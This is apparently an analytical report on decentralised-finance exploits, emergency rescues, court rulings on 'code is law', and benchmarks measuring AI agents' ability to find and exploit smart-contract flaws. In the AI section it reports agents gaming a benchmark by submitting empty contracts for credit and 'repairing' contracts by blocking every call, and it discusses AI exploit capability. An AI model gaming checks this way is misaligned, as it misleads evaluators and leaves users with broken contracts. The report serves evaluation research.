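Prosecutors point out in an appeal that people paused Mango's platform in response to Eisenberg's October 2022 trade (DL News, *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*). By then he had withdrawn about $110 million, so Mango's token holders bargained with him. They approved a settlement in which he returned about $67 million, kept the rest, and received their promise not to seek criminal charges. The promise did not bind prosecutors, who charged him anyway.

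Halting a network can help its operators get better terms in such a bargain. In September 2026, self-described white hats, meaning hackers who claim to act protectively, withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin from the Liquid Network. Its operators stopped the network and asked exchanges to suspend deposits of its token, which made the money harder to cash out. White reports that the hackers returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept about 600, worth roughly $48 million.

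In March 2025, validators at Hyperliquid, a trading platform with its own blockchain, overruled a market price. A trader had manoeuvred the platform's shared vault, which holds customers' deposits, into a large bet against a thinly traded token called JELLY. The token's price then jumped, and the vault faced a paper loss of more than $10 million. The validators voted to close the market and settled all open bets at a price far below the current one.

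The vault avoided the loss, but the validators also cancelled the gains of some people who had presumably bet on JELLY honestly. The platform's foundation promised to compensate everyone except the accounts it had flagged, so the foundation itself decided who had been honest. A stock exchange can also cancel trades after a manipulation, but it does so under published procedures and a regulator's supervision.

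No one had to overrule the code to stop the suspicious proposal that Binance helped to defeat in August 2026, because members voted it down. Binance had noticed the proposal, urged the project's team to gather votes against it, and contacted other exchanges, which suspended deposits of the token so that a successful attacker would have trouble selling it. This account comes from Binance, which has not named the project, so outsiders can't check how much its warning mattered. Faridi adds that no outside security provider had flagged the proposal.

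### What a rescue needs

| Intervention | What kept the money within reach | Who acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | a 27-day wait before withdrawal | miners and users | about 12m ether available to investors |
| Mango Markets, 2022 | nothing | token holders, by bargaining | about $67m of $110m |
| Hyperliquid, March 2025 | bets that were still open | validators | a paper loss of over $10m cancelled |
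| Cetus, May 2025 | validators' refusal to process transfers | validators, then a vote | $162m frozen of $220m stolen |
| Gnosis Chain, December 2025 | a freeze | the bridge board, then a vote | $9.4m |
| Unnamed DAO, August 2026 | a vote still in progress | members, with Binance's help | all of $1.2m |
| Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | two halted blockchains | validators | about $7.7m of $9.5m |

In all but one of these cases, something held the money in place while people decided what to do. Such chances to intervene are fairly common, but few people are ready to use them. Zhou and colleagues found that 56 per cent of attacks left time for a rescue. Elem and Talmon collected 601 exploits from 2016 to 2026 in which an emergency power could in theory have helped, but somebody used such a power in only 130 of them.

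Among 52 interventions examined closely, those that a few keyholders could carry out alone typically contained the damage in about 30 minutes. Appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes took days or weeks. Half an hour is too slow to stop the first transaction of a flash-loan attack, but a response that fast can save whatever the attacker has not yet taken or moved.

Votes nevertheless had the highest average success rate, at 87.8 per cent, against 54.4 per cent for councils and 38.0 per cent for keyholders. This does not show that voting is the best way to stop a theft, because the vote figure comes from only five cases, including The DAO and Gnosis Chain, and Elem and Talmon warn that in several of them someone else had frozen the funds first. People also rarely hold a month-long vote when the money is already gone, which may raise the average for votes.

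A delay helps only if someone has the authority to act during it. Term Finance's rules included a delay before a vote took effect, but BlockSec notes that no guardian could cancel a proposal in that time. Even someone who had spotted and understood the hostile proposals would have needed to win the vote to stop them.

The rescuers also need broad agreement about what the rules were for. In the case of Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, hardly anyone thought the rules were meant to let whoever found a flaw take the money. After the theft, validators froze most of the stolen money, and Cetus called for a vote on recovering it. Holders of 90.9 per cent of the stake voted yes, and the Sui Foundation abstained.

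Venus had no such agreement in September 2021. A group called Team Bravo won a vote, by 1.29 million to 1.19 million, on a proposal to give it voting power and funding. The original team cancelled the result, according to The Block's *Binance Smart Chain's Venus Project squashes hostile takeover attempt* (2021). The proposal may have been a raid, and only 16 addresses had supported it. But the original team stood to lose control, and it could have cancelled an honest challenger's narrow win too.

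### Who should hold the switch?

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks smart contracts remove a safeguard, writing in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025) that "a human process is actually a security feature." A person can recognise a bad outcome that no programmer thought to describe in a runtime check. People at Neutron, for example, did not need to predict a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover" to see that it should not pay out.

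Elem and Talmon try to weigh this benefit against its price. They write the expected cost of an emergency arrangement m as

C(m) + Σ Pr(h) · (T(m) · D(h) + B(m)),

where the sum runs over the possible kinds of attack h. Pr(h) is the chance of each attack, D(h) the damage it does per minute, and T(m) the number of minutes people need to stop it. B(m) is the one-time harm that the intervention does to bystanders, such as the Cosmos Hub's other users. C(m) is the cost of giving somebody the power at all, which a protocol bears even if no attack ever comes, because users trust it less.

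Suppose a protocol faces a 10 per cent chance each year of an attack that drains $200,000 a minute. If keyholders need 30 minutes to stop it, the protocol loses $6 million, for an expected loss of $600,000 a year. If a council needs 75 minutes, the protocol loses $15 million, for an expected loss of $1.5 million a year. Assuming both do the same harm to bystanders, the council is the better choice only if distrust of keyholders costs the protocol at least $900,000 a year more than distrust of the council.

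Nobody knows how to measure that distrust, and Elem and Talmon describe such quantities as aids to thinking that a designer can't estimate with confidence. The formula also assumes that damage accumulates at a steady rate. If an attacker takes everything in one transaction, a faster response saves nothing unless the money can still be recovered afterwards.

Opponents of emergency powers can point out that many users don't know the powers exist. A survey of 166 blockchains cited by Elem and Talmon found 16 with active functions for freezing funds and another 19 that could add them with small changes. VeChain, one of the 16, objected to the description "hidden" because its members had voted for its blocklist in 2019. The objection seems fair, though the vote may matter little to a customer whose account is on the list.

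People also tend to intervene in the largest exploits. The 130 exploits in which they did so make up 22 per cent of Elem and Talmon's eligible cases but account for $7.51 billion of the $9.60 billion lost. The average loss was about $58 million when people intervened and about $4.4 million when nobody did. This may be because large protocols can afford to monitor their contracts, and because halting a blockchain over a small theft could do more harm than good.

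These powers are also a target for thieves, as the compromised keys at Drift showed. A protocol that adds an emergency key to protect itself from outsiders who exploit its code also gives thieves another way to attack it.

Emergency keys with narrow powers seem to work at least as well as those with broad ones. In Elem and Talmon's sample, actions against single accounts or features contained 43.5 per cent of the damage on average, and actions against whole protocols or blockchains 40.4 per cent. The difference is too small to show that narrow powers are better, but it gives designers little reason to choose broad ones. Curve gives its emergency group narrow powers, which let it stop the issue of new tokens but not freeze deposits or withdrawals. StakeWise's team went further after its rescue and started a vote to give up the power it had just used. Giving it up would protect users from a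 stolen key but would also prevent anyone from repeating the rescue.

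## What did courts decide when the code allowed it?

Prosecutors can bring charges even after the victims of an exploit have settled, as they did in the Mango Markets case. Defendants seldom dispute which transactions they sent. They argue that the contracts accepted those transactions under published rules, so no crime occurred. Two judges in New York have acquitted such defendants of fraud, but neither held that whatever the code permits is lawful.

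### The argument that code is law

Coin Center, a Washington group that campaigns for the right to use cryptocurrency, made the argument in unusually strong terms in a brief supporting the Peraire-Bueno brothers, who took about $25 million from sandwich bots in April 2023. Coin Center (2025) argues that honesty on a blockchain means only "obeying the specified rules of consensus articulated in the protocol software". Software can check whether a validator has obeyed those rules without any information about motives.

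Ethereum's rules are narrow on purpose. Its designers expected the strangers who run it to be selfish, so they relied on mathematical checks and automatic penalties. If validators also had to follow an unwritten standard of fairness, somebody would have to decide what it required and would then have power over everyone else.

The brothers' validator signed two conflicting blocks, so the network's software automatically took part of its deposit, a penalty called slashing. Coin Center regards this as the complete punishment, a cost that every validator can weigh in advance. It adds that the bots' owners were competitors who had risked large sums to exploit ordinary users, and that losing to a competitor is not a legal injury.

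Finally, the brief argues that people are entitled to fair notice of what the criminal law forbids before they act, and that even informal customs were unsettled because validators had replaced miners only seven months before the incident. It quotes Justice Cardozo's warning, in a 1934 Supreme Court opinion, against "rules artificially developed, and imposed from without".

The point about notice is good, but the point about slashing is much weaker. A validator's whole deposit of 32 ether was worth roughly $58,000 in April 2023, so losing all of it would have cost the brothers about 0.2 per cent of what they took. Ethereum's designers probably did not mean this as the price of taking $25 million. The penalty was also for signing two blocks, whereas the brothers got their advantage from a relay, which is outside software with its own purpose. Coin Center notes that nobody called for a hard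 fork to reverse the brothers' gains, as people had after The DAO exploit, but that may only show that few people sympathised with the operators of sandwich bots.

### The cash machine that paid anyone

On the opposing view, theft depends on whether the owner consented and fraud on whether somebody lied, and the fact that a machine paid settles neither question. The High Court of Australia considered a simple version of the problem in *Kennison v Daire* (1986). A man had closed his bank account but kept his card, and he used it to take $200 from a cash machine. The machine was offline and couldn't check accounts, and the bank had programmed it to pay up to $200 to anyone with a card and the matching number. He argued that the bank had consented by programming the machine that way.

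The court upheld his conviction for larceny. Making the theft easy didn't mean the bank had agreed to give money to people without accounts. The card and number were a proxy for having money in the bank, and the judges readily based their decision on the proxy's purpose.

DeFi defendants have one advantage that the man did not. He had agreed to the bank's terms, and everyone knows roughly what a bank account is. Many protocols have no such agreement with their users, and some publicly present the code as the agreement, as The DAO did explicitly in its terms. An owner who has announced that the code is final will find it harder to claim later that she never consented to what it did.

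### *United States v. Eisenberg*

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023) accused Eisenberg of scheming to "fraudulently obtain" about $110 million from Mango Markets and its investors by driving up the price of his own collateral. After a ten-day trial in 2024, the jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions, for two unrelated reasons.

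Subramanian set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had held the trial in the wrong place. American prosecutors have to try a crime where at least an essential part of it happened, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) describes the two links to southern New York that the government offered. A company working for one of the exchanges had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw his tokens. Subramanian ruled that neither link showed that an essential part of the offences had happened there.

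A ruling on venue doesn't clear the defendant. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) notes that the ruling left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute those two charges again. The charges that best described what Eisenberg had done to the price of MNGO failed, but the court didn't rule that the trade was lawful.

Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence didn't support the charge. Wire fraud requires a false statement or pretence about something that matters, and Eisenberg had mostly just traded. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that prosecutors in such cases often argue that the conduct itself implied something false. Here they argued that by pressing Mango's "borrow" button, Eisenberg had implied that he would repay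 and that his collateral was valuable.

Subramanian rejected both claims. Mango had no terms of service and had not asked users to promise repayment. In a passage that DL News quotes, he wrote that "there was just the word 'borrow,'" and that the button could as easily have read "access collateral". The platform had measured the collateral's value itself, so Eisenberg "didn't represent anything untrue".

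The government appealed. In their December 2025 brief, prosecutors accuse the judge of ignoring evidence and argue that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also cite Mango's user guide, which said that borrowers had to pay interest and keep their accounts' "Health Ratio" above zero until they repaid. They add that people can commit fraud without signing a contract, and that Mango's code was no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans.

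The guide explained to users in English what borrowing meant, but it is less clear that borrowing amounted to a promise to repay. A protocol that can liquidate collateral is designed on the assumption that some borrowers will not repay. Similarly, a pawnshop customer who never intends to reclaim his watch hasn't lied to anyone, though he would have if the watch were a fake.

Eisenberg's collateral was real in the sense that people were paying the quoted price for MNGO. But he had created that price himself and could expect it to collapse when he stopped buying. Market manipulation law exists to decide whether that is a kind of deception, but the charges under that law failed because they were brought in the wrong venue.

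The prosecutors have a better argument about who should decide. A judge can overturn a guilty verdict for lack of evidence only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. The jurors apparently thought that "borrow" had its ordinary meaning on a lending platform. If the word was ambiguous, it was arguably their job to interpret it.

The appeal is before the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and appears to be undecided as of early December 2026. In mid-November, Toon was still describing the charges as overturned.

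### *United States v. Peraire-Bueno*

The prosecutors of the Peraire-Bueno brothers also had to find a lie, although the brothers had dealt only with bots and a relay. The government argued that anyone who runs a validator implicitly presents himself as an honest one, and that the brothers had deceived the others by behaving differently. Coin Center's brief attacked this argument, which became known as the "honest validator" theory.

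At trial, prosecutors gave the example of a bot that had exchanged $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25 when the brothers interrupted its trades. The jurors could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, after 18 days (Okoth, 2025). The jurors had written to her, "Some cried. Many have not slept," according to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*.

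The brothers then asked Clarke to acquit them herself, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025), another advocacy group, supported their request. She acquitted them on 16 November 2026, finding that the government had failed to prove any material misrepresentation.

*The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the brothers' validator signed a block summary, called a header, with two important fields falsely set to zero. The Ultrasound relay did not check those fields before releasing the block's contents. Clarke wrote that the false data "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", so it was not material, and a false statement must be material to count as fraud.

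This makes more sense for software than for a person. If a bank clerk approves a loan without reading an application full of lies, the applicant can still be guilty of fraud, because the test in American criminal law is whether the lies were capable of influencing the decision, and the clerk could have read them. Fields that nobody had programmed the relay to read could not have influenced it.

The zeros in the header helped the brothers by making the block invalid. The network rejected it, which left them free to publish their own version, but the zeros did not convince anyone of anything. The signature did influence the relay, but it was genuine. To treat it as a lie, prosecutors had to argue that signing implied a promise to publish that block and no other, which brought them back to the honest validator theory.

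Clarke found nothing to support such a promise. She called Ethereum "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", without the safeguards of a regulated market. The brothers' scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, she wrote, but it contained no misrepresentation that could be the basis for fraud. The money laundering charge failed too, because without a fraud there were no criminal proceeds to launder. (Toon also lists a charge of conspiracy to receive stolen property, which is missing from Chowdhary's account of the acquittal.)

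One awkward result of this reasoning is that the less a program checks, the harder it is to defraud. If the relay had checked the two fields, it would have rejected the header and the brothers would have got nothing. Because it did not check them, it revealed its secret data, but under this reasoning the false values could not have defrauded it.

Clarke limited her decision to whether the evidence supported the charges. She said she was not deciding whether the brothers' conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged ...". That leaves open charges under other laws, such as those on computer access, and civil claims by the bots' owners.

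The brothers can't be tried again. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after the jury has failed to agree. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because his jury had convicted him, so an appeals court could restore the verdict. If the Second Circuit restores it, its reasoning could weaken Clarke's for future defendants, but the brothers' acquittal would stand.

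### Shakeeb Ahmed and Andean Medjedovic

Shakeeb Ahmed, a security engineer, took about $9 million from one exchange on the Solana blockchain in July 2022 and $3.6 million from another, Nirvana Finance, later that month. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud in December 2023 and received a three-year prison sentence. Prosecutors called his conviction the first for hacking a smart contract.

In the first theft, Ahmed supplied false price data, and the contract used it to pay him fees he had not earned. Clarke's reasoning would probably not have helped him there, because the software did read the false data and act on it. The Nirvana theft is a harder case because it involved no obvious lie. Ahmed used a flash loan to buy the protocol's token for less than its designers had meant to charge, then sold it back at a profit. A prosecutor would have had to argue that using a public contract in an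 unintended way is unauthorised access to a computer. Ahmed pleaded guilty, so no court tested that argument at a trial.

In February 2025 prosecutors in Brooklyn accused Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian who was then at large, of taking about $65 million from two protocols, Indexed Finance and KyberSwap, by trading in ways that made their pools miscalculate prices. The charges include wire fraud and damage to a protected computer. Appeals from Brooklyn's federal court also go to the Second Circuit, so the outcome of the appeal in Eisenberg's case will matter for the fraud charge.

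What the code allowed should matter much less for another charge, attempted extortion. Prosecutors say that after the KyberSwap theft, Medjedovic demanded control of the protocol in exchange for returning part of the money. If he did, he made that demand to people in plain language, and no smart contract rule allowed it.

### Paris and Singapore

A French court ruled on the question about access that Ahmed's plea had left undecided. In February 2023 a man took about $8.5 million from Platypus, a protocol on the Avalanche blockchain. Its contract had a function for emergency withdrawals that returned his collateral without checking whether he still owed a loan. By the earlier tests, that is a programming error. He said he was an ethical hacker who had meant to return the money for a reward. In December 2023 a Paris court acquitted him and his brother. It reasoned that he had not broken into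 anything by calling a function open to the public, and it did not accept that using the flaw was fraud.

The most careful judicial discussion of intent in automated trading comes from *Quoine v B2C2*, a contract dispute in Singapore that did not involve a smart contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using its own software. On 19 April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and most of its offers disappeared. Quoine's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, at whatever price was available.

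The only price available was B2C2's. Its programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when market data was thin. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether at about 250 times their market value. It received some 3,092 bitcoin, then worth about $3.7 million. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its own terms said that completed orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

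Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had plainly been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had taken advantage. Such a claim depends on what the other side knew about the mistake, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. In 2020 the Court of Appeal decided by four to one that what counted was the programmer's knowledge up to the time of the trades. The test was whether he had written the fallback knowing that only a mistaken person would ever accept such an offer, and meaning to profit from it. The judges found that he had not, so Quoine had broken its contract.

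The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought it obvious that a serious computer error had occurred and would have let Quoine reverse them. His test is closer to how most people judge a windfall. The majority's test gives more protection to people who profit by accident, but it would give little to anyone who studied a contract, found a flaw and wrote a program to exploit it.

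The trial judge limited his reasoning to programs that do only what they are programmed to do. He expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

### Does the law recognise an intent behind the code?

These judges were willing to look for a purpose outside the code. Clarke wrote of the "spirit" of MEV-Boost's design, a word that would make no sense if the design were only its code. Subramanian looked for terms of service before concluding that Mango had none. The Singapore court examined why a programmer had chosen the number 10. These approaches conflict with the strong version of "code is law", in which the program is the only evidence of what the parties agreed.

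But a purpose isn't a legal duty just because a judge can see it. Clarke's description of the brothers is close to a definition of specification gaming, but she acquitted them because federal fraud law punishes material lies and she found none. Mango involved an unsafe rule, while the MEV-Boost and Platypus cases involved missing checks, yet the defendants escaped fraud convictions in all three. Courts therefore can't be relied on to separate gaming from other exploits.

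No appeals court has yet decided whether pushing up a price that only a smart contract relies on is fraud. The American acquittals also left open whether taking unintended payouts is theft, and whether depositors could sue to get their money back. A civil claimant would usually need to prove less than a prosecutor, and might not have to prove that the defendant lied.

It is also unclear how much a protocol could gain by writing its purpose down. Both New York judges mentioned the lack of terms, which suggests that a clear rule against borrowing against collateral whose price the borrower has manipulated might have changed the result. But anyone can send transactions to a contract without visiting the website where the terms appear. The terms would also need to define price manipulation, because every purchase from a trading pool moves the price a little.

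## What happens when AI agents search for these exploits?

Researchers have tested AI agents on copies of real blockchains and scored them by how much money they took. The agents are language models that can write programs, run them and try again. They have the same objective as human attackers, which is to finish with more money than they started with. Courts had to work out what Eisenberg and the Peraire-Bueno brothers intended, but the agents' objective is known because the researchers chose it.

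An agent that drains a contract in these tests is doing what its testers want, so it isn't reward hacking. In some tests it does this by gaming the contract's rule, and in others by just exploiting a programming mistake.

### Scored by the money

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes run by MATS and the AI company Anthropic, published a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) called SCONE-bench. It contains 405 smart contracts that people exploited between 2020 and 2025, and excludes thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. Together, ten AI models exploited 207 of the contracts (51 per cent) and took 550.1 million simulated dollars.

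The models had probably read about many of those thefts during training, so a fairer test used only the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Three models together exploited 19 of these, or 56 per cent, for up to $4.6 million. Models from a year earlier exploited 2 per cent, for about $5,000.

Two contracts accounted for 92 per cent of the $4.6 million, leaving roughly $370,000 for the other 17. On one of the two, Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million, because Opus also drained other pools with the same weakness. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is why dollars are a better measure than a count of successes. That seems right for a single contract, but measuring in dollars also makes their headline trend, a doubling of takings every 1.3 months, depend heavily on one or two contracts.

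The paper's claim that current agents could have carried out more than half of 2025's blockchain exploits is too broad, because its sample excludes attacks that used stolen keys or deception, which accounted for most of the money lost.

Anthropic repeated the test in May 2026 with a small sample of 12 contracts whose exploits were reported after every model's training data ended. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. They put the doubling time for recent models at 0.7 months.

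### Finding, repairing and exploiting

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, also tests whether agents can defend a contract. The contract flaws it uses come from 40 audits, mostly public contests. Agents have to find the flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, or exploit them on a private blockchain.

Sources disagree slightly about EVMbench's size and scores. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives 120 flaws and best scores of 72 per cent for exploitation, 41.5 per cent for repair and 45.6 per cent for detection. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives 117 flaws and a best exploitation score of 71.0 per cent, up from 33.3 per cent for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier. OpenAI doesn't explain why the number of flaws and the best score changed.

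According to the security company Cantina, the launch version had 120 flaws for the detection task but only 45 for repair and 24 for exploitation. So the best agent exploited 72 per cent of 24 selected flaws, which is far fewer than "most smart contract vulnerabilities".

OpenAI reports that agents did best at exploitation, "where the objective is explicit: continue iterating until funds are drained". When looking for flaws, they sometimes stopped after finding one. An attacker's success is easy to express as a number, but it is much harder to specify what it means for a contract to be safe and still do its job.

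### When the answer list is wrong

EVMbench's detection task compares an agent's report with a list of flaws that human auditors found. The list is a proxy for the flaws that exist, and it contains mistakes. In March 2026, OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the newest audits in the dataset and concluded that at least four entries marked as high severity don't work as exploits. One entry describes a trader cancelling the same order twice to collect two refunds, but the contract rejects the second cancellation. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells audits and is developing AI tools, but anyone can check its reasoning against the code.

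Suppose the list has 120 entries, four of them imaginary. One agent finds 54 real flaws, correctly dismisses the imaginary ones, and scores 45.0 per cent. Another finds 52 real flaws, also reports the four imaginary ones, and scores 46.7 per cent. The second agent ranks higher although it found fewer real flaws and raised four false alarms. The benchmark is therefore hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because the proxy return J₁ went up while the true return J₂ went down.

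Four entries can't overturn a large lead like the one in a later test on the same list, where the best agent found 57 entries and the runner-up found 45. But only four entries separated sixth place from fourteenth, so the ranking in that range means little. The exploitation task is less exposed to this problem because an agent can't make money from a flaw that doesn't exist.

Another weakness is that the score counts only the listed flaws, because OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether any other reported issue is a false alarm or something the human auditors missed. An agent could therefore improve its score by reporting everything that looks remotely suspicious, which a real auditor would then have to check.

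AI agents have already gamed a benchmark built from smart contract exploits. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases its tests on 541 past incidents. An early version gave partial credit for any exploit program that compiled, so agents submitted empty contracts. Agents also "repaired" contracts by making the faulty function reject every call, which blocked legitimate users as well as attackers. The final version requires past legitimate transactions to keep working. Under that rule, one model's repairs blocked 98.9 per cent of attacks, but only 1.1 per cent of its repairs also left the contract usable.

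### Why the scores range from zero to 100 per cent

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, doubted that scores on old audit contests would carry over to new thefts. They tested 26 combinations of model and software on EVMbench's detection task, and the best found 47.5 per cent of the flaws, close to the original result. The rankings were much less stable, as one version of Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on EVMbench but last of eight on 22 real incidents that happened after the models came out.

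On those incidents, the best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be scored. But the five agents tested on exploitation made no profit on any of the 22 incidents, in 110 attempts. Two of the three researchers have ties to BlockSec, a security company that sells the human expertise they recommend.

| Test | Cases for exploitation | Best exploitation result | Best detection result |
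|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 34 | 56% (three models together) | not tested |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 24 | 72% | 46% |
| Peng and colleagues, new incidents | 22 | 0% | 65% |
| SCONE-bench, May 2026 | 12 | 100% | not tested |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 | 44% | 38% |

The exploitation figures measure different things. SCONE-bench counts the contracts agents exploited, while CyberChainBench averages the share of the real attacker's profit that an agent matched. The tests also gave agents different amounts of help. SCONE-bench allowed eight attempts at each contract, and CyberChainBench told agents which function was at fault. Peng and colleagues gave no hints and ran their tests in early March, before some of the stronger models existed. Their result of zero looks fair for those agents under hard conditions, but by May it was a poor guide to what the best model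 could do.

They also disputed EVMbench's conclusion that finding flaws was the main difficulty. The Decoder reports that hints raised exploitation from 63 to 96 per cent, which supports EVMbench. But the main difficulty may depend on the kind of flaw. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* looked only at price manipulation, the category closest to specification gaming, and argues that noticing that a price can be moved is much easier than making money from it. The news site Coinlive reports that the agent succeeded in 10 per cent of 20 past cases on its own and in 70 per cent when it had knowledge drawn from earlier attacks.

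That gap seems to be closing. The medium-difficulty cases in CyberChainBench typically need several steps and a flash loan, and the best agent scored 50.5 per cent on them, higher than on the easy cases. Vote takeovers remain almost untested because nearly all the cases fit into a single transaction.

All these scores predate several generations of models, so they are best read as a minimum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) noted in June that Claude Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on security benchmarks. It also cited sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several of these benchmarks, which suggests that more than one company had models this capable.

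### Real attacks and real rescues

The use of AI in a real theft is hard to document because a transaction looks the same whether a person or an AI composed it. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* says that attackers use AI tools to scan obsolete contracts in bulk, and it counts 33 thefts from old contracts on BNB Chain in six months. Most were small, from $10,000 to a few hundred thousand dollars. The pattern fits automated search, but it doesn't show that attackers used a language model, since they have copied and automated exploits for years without one.

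Defenders have more reason than attackers to talk about their tools. Gizmodo reports that a researcher at the security firm Spearbit credited Claude Code with helping him find a critical bug in the contracts of Aztec, an Ethereum rollup. More recently, researchers using AI found 37 critical vulnerabilities in November 2026, according to figures from the bug-bounty company Immunefi cited in Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026).

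Finding a flaw doesn't always help the owner, though. Xiao and colleagues also ran two models in simulation on 2,849 live contracts with no known weaknesses. Each model found two new flaws, and both flaws were programming errors by the tests used earlier. The researchers got no reply from one contract's developers and found no way to contact the other's. An anonymous white hat rescued the money in the first contract and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

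Many contracts can't be repaired. Of the 541 exploited contracts in CyberChainBench, only 153 were designed to let the owner replace the code. For the rest, a defender who finds a flaw can warn depositors or try to move the money before a thief does.

### Does cheaper search turn neglect into losses?

A badly written rule can survive for years if nobody thinks it worth examining. Let c be the cost of searching one contract, q the share of contracts in which the search finds a profitable flaw, and v the average amount such a flaw yields. Searching pays when

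q · v > c.

In the test on live contracts, running GPT-5 cost $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws in 2,849 contracts, worth an average of $1,847 each. That comes to about $1.30 per contract, a profit of eight cents. The search would have broken even at an average of $1,738 per flaw.

If a human expert spent $100 worth of time on each contract and found flaws at the same rate, the break-even figure would be about $142,000. Contracts holding less than that were protected mostly because they weren't worth an expert's time. The threshold for AI agents should keep falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the computation needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70 per cent. If the cost of a search fell as much, an agent would break even on a flaw worth about $520.

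The arithmetic is correct, and the argument applies to unsafe rules as well as to programming errors. But it depends on agents finding real flaws often enough, and an estimate of q based on two discoveries is very rough. Defenders can run the same search before a contract launches. This protects new contracts better than abandoned ones, because abandoned contracts have nobody to pay for a search, even at $1.22.

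If cheap search were already causing losses, we would expect more thefts through code, most of them small and many from old contracts. CertiK's count of incidents other than phishing rose by about a third, from 213 in the first half of 2025 to 281 in the first half of 2026. Phishing, in which a thief tricks somebody into giving away access or money, fell from 132 incidents to 63, so the total barely changed, from 345 to 344. Code flaws accounted for 204 of the 281 incidents, and a growing share of them were in contracts more than a year old. The security company Nominis likewise concluded from June's incidents that attackers increasingly prefer dormant contracts that still hold money.

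There are other possible causes. The number of old contracts grows every year, so their share of exploited contracts would rise even if attackers never changed their methods. Trackers may also have become better at recording small thefts.

The record totals are weaker evidence than the shift towards old code. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites Immunefi's count of 207 hacks in the first half, the most Immunefi has recorded in any six months. Basis Desk reports that the count had reached 377 by the end of November, with losses of $8.84 billion. But $7.3 billion of the losses came from breaches of infrastructure and private keys, which a search of contract code wouldn't explain.

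Immunefi's two totals also imply about 34 hacks a month from July to November, almost exactly the rate in the first half. Late additions may raise the later rate, but it shows nothing like the doubling every few weeks that agents showed in simulation. One reason may be that the simulations use contracts already known to be vulnerable, whereas a real attacker has to find them before anyone else does and can empty each one only once.

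The counts could also be missing the small thefts that we would expect cheaper search to cause. CertiK's median loss was $138,703, about 75 times the value of the average flaw that the agents found in live contracts, and trackers may never record a $1,000 theft from an abandoned contract. Cheaper search probably explains some of the rise in small thefts from old code, but so far very little of the money lost in 2026.

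## How closely do these cases resemble reward hacking in AI systems?

In all four kinds of exploit, someone satisfied a written rule after the proxy it relied on had stopped serving the rule's purpose. The assumption that failed was usually unwritten.

| Kind of case | Written rule | Proxy | Purpose | Unstated assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-loan attack | Lend against collateral at a pool's current price | The price at that instant | Savers get their money back | Nobody can afford to move the pool's price, even for a moment |
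| Price manipulation | Lend against collateral at its reported value | Reported price times number of tokens | Savers get their money back | Borrowers can't affect the price, and the whole holding would sell near it |
| Governance takeover | Carry out any proposal that wins the vote | Tokens voted | Decisions reflect the judgement of people who will live with them | Winning costs more than the treasury is worth, or somebody will object in time |
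| Transaction ordering | Complete a trade if the user gets at least her minimum | The minimum she set | She gets a fair price | Nobody can see her trade and act before it |

In a 2016 essay quoted in *From Asimov’s Laws to Ethereum’s Protocol*, Buterin wrote that researchers in AI safety and blockchain economics were working on "fundamentally the same problem", how to regulate a complex and clever system with a simple and inflexible one. The DAO exploit happened that same year. Neither he nor the AI researchers cited below sorted exploits into kinds, so how well the rows fit their categories is a matter of interpretation.

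### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides such failures into four kinds.

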